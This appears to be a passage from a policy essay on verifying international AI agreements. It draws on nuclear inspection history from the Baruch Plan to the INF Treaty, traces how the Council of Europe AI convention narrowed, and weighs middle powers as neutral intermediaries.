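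The American offer also has a strategic purpose. The 2025 order on AI exports aims to have American technologies, standards and governance models adopted worldwide, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. A country that accepts the offer may keep its data private, but its supplier will know which chips it bought and roughly how much AI training they allow. The United States could thus learn about many national programmes through trade while revealing little about its own. The buyers therefore have an interest in an agreement that makes disclosure mutual, although few have asked for one.

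### From the Baruch Plan to the INF Treaty

The Soviet Union raised all these objections to nuclear inspection and then accepted inspectors at its missile sites. The change took four decades.

On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working.

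Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months. The Soviet government argued that Baruch's authority would be run by a Western majority and would interfere in the Soviet economy. The Soviet Union was also building its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949, and the plan would have stopped that work while the United States still had atomic weapons. At the end of 1946 ten members of the Commission voted for the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but without Soviet consent it was never adopted.

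The Soviet government was willing to accept some inspection. In June 1947 it offered periodic visits to declared atomic facilities and special investigations of suspected violations. The United States and its allies thought this too weak to detect cheating.

At the Geneva summit in July 1955, President Eisenhower made a narrower proposal, known as Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed it as espionage. The exchange would also have been uneven, because Soviet officials could already learn a lot about American bases from maps and newspapers, while Americans knew little about the Soviet interior.

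Although the Soviet Union had refused aerial inspection, American U-2 spy planes began to cross its territory in July 1956 and photographed far fewer long-range bombers than the US Air Force had feared. Spy satellites followed in 1960. In the 1972 nuclear arms agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites for verification and promised not to interfere with them, so neither had to admit foreign inspectors.

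The Soviet Union changed its position on visits in 1986. In July it let American scientists from a private environmental group set up earthquake sensors near its nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. In September it signed a European agreement in Stockholm accepting inspections of military exercises that it had no right to refuse. On 8 December 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

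The United States and the Soviet Union each declared the number and location of their missiles and updated the figures every six months. Inspectors checked the first declarations on site, watched the missiles being destroyed and could at first make up to 20 short-notice visits a year. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

The closest parallel to a state-owned AI developer is the Soviet state's missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals region, which had made one of the banned missiles. It still made a permitted missile with a similar first stage, so up to 30 American inspectors lived nearby and checked what left the gate, sometimes with X-ray equipment. They could not enter the assembly halls. Soviet inspectors did the same at a private company's plant in Utah. Checking the gate works well for missiles that have to leave by rail, but a trained model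 can be sent out over a network.

During the INF talks, the United States demanded inspections almost anywhere at short notice. When Soviet negotiators showed that they might agree, American agencies and allies realised that Soviet inspectors could then enter sensitive sites in their own countries, so in August 1987 Washington asked for a narrower system.

Historians offer several explanations for the Soviet change:

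- Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and thought that secrecy harmed the country. The Chernobyl accident strengthened that view.
- The treaty removed American Pershing II missiles from West Germany, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes.
- Satellites had already exposed much of what secrecy used to protect.
- Soviet scientists who knew Western colleagues persuaded the leadership that inspection was practical, as the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999).

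Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 fits the timing of Soviet acceptance of inspections much better than satellites, which cannot explain it because they had been photographing Soviet bases for a quarter of a century. The terms had also improved. The INF inspections were mutual, covered one class of weapon and ended after 13 years, whereas the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan would have been permanent and would have owned Soviet mines. The law had hardly changed, since the Wimbledon judgment was already 23 years old when Gromyko rejected the plan.

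Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty did not permanently settle disputes over compliance. They ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

### How the Council of Europe convention narrowed

The AI convention shows the effect of objections raised during drafting. Who wanted the limits in the final text matters more here than exactly what those limits are.

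| Text | Private actors | Defence and national security |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of January 2023 | Covered along with public bodies | Excluded AI for national defence |
| Draft of December 2023 | Coverage in dispute | Excluded defence; offered three versions of a national security clause |
| Text agreed in March 2024 | Each party chooses how to address their risks | Excludes defence; broad exclusion for national security |

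The negotiations were partly secret. In early 2023 the committee moved the drafting into a group open only to governments that might sign, so civil society organisations could no longer observe the bargaining. The news site Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for this because it did not want outsiders to see its positions. Most of what the public knows about individual governments' positions therefore comes from leaks.

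According to media reports that Babická and Giacomin cite, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted to limit the treaty's coverage of private actors. Most of the world's leading AI companies are American, so the United States had the most to lose from wider coverage. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted the treaty to cover companies. The AI Act was about to bind companies in Europe anyway, and a narrow treaty would have left their foreign competitors with lighter duties.

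The final wording, which leaves the choice of measures to each party, gave both sides part of what they wanted.

It is harder to establish which governments were responsible for the national security clause, because the draft published in December 2023 lists the competing versions without naming their supporters. The United States was not the only party that wanted room for its intelligence services. EU member states had added a national security exclusion to their version of the AI Act in December 2022. Defence was never really open to negotiation, because the Council of Europe's statute excludes it from the organisation's scope.

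These concessions led governments to sign, but have not so far led to any reports. All four governments that reportedly resisted the wider scope have signed, but only the EU has ratified, and it chose to cover private actors fully. The objectors lowered the minimum for everyone, but could not stop a willing government from doing more. The weaker wording will apply to every party that ratifies, even if the United States never does.

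Better wording might not have changed the outcome. A convention that covered companies and intelligence agencies on equal terms would probably have lost the American signature in 2024, and perhaps the British one. It might still have received only one ratification.

### Middle powers as intermediaries

One proposed way around the objections is for a third country to hold the information. A middle power, meaning a capable state that is not a great power, might receive declarations from both the United States and China, or test their models and report only the result. The jointly guarded data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would also need a host.

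Middle powers already organise much of the international diplomacy on AI. South Korea and the Netherlands brought the first resolution on military AI to the UN General Assembly, Costa Rica and Spain led the talks that created the UN's Dialogue and Panel, and El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue. Chairing requires only fairness, but holding two rivals' confidential information also requires technical skill, good security and the trust of both.

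Countries with the skill to test advanced AI models often lack the trust of rival governments. Britain told the Security Council that its AI Security Institute had more dedicated researchers than any other country's, but Britain is also one of America's closest intelligence partners. Russia objected to the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France as closed clubs. By the summer of 2026, Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, had 24 signatories, including Germany and the Netherlands. Unusually, Kazakhstan belongs to Pax Silica and also helped to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization. It might be acceptable to both America and China, though it has little experience of testing advanced models.

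A host country's formal neutrality does not guarantee that foreign intelligence agencies cannot read the records either. In 2020 journalists revealed that American and West German intelligence agencies had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, and had rigged many of the machines so that they could read the customers' messages. Chinese officials would remember this if Switzerland offered to store their training records.

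Outside help also works only if both rivals want it. In August 1986 Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. The Soviet Union welcomed the offer, but the United States, which wanted to keep testing, declined it. Washington and Beijing now discuss AI directly and have not asked for an intermediary.

Middle powers may be more useful in showing that a method works. From 2007 Britain and Norway studied how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that a warhead had been destroyed without learning its design. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear power and a harmless radioactive source standing in for the warhead. Switzerland and Thailand could try something similar with AI by having Thai inspectors check a Swiss declaration about the Apertus model. Its developers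 have already published the model, so a mistake would expose very little.
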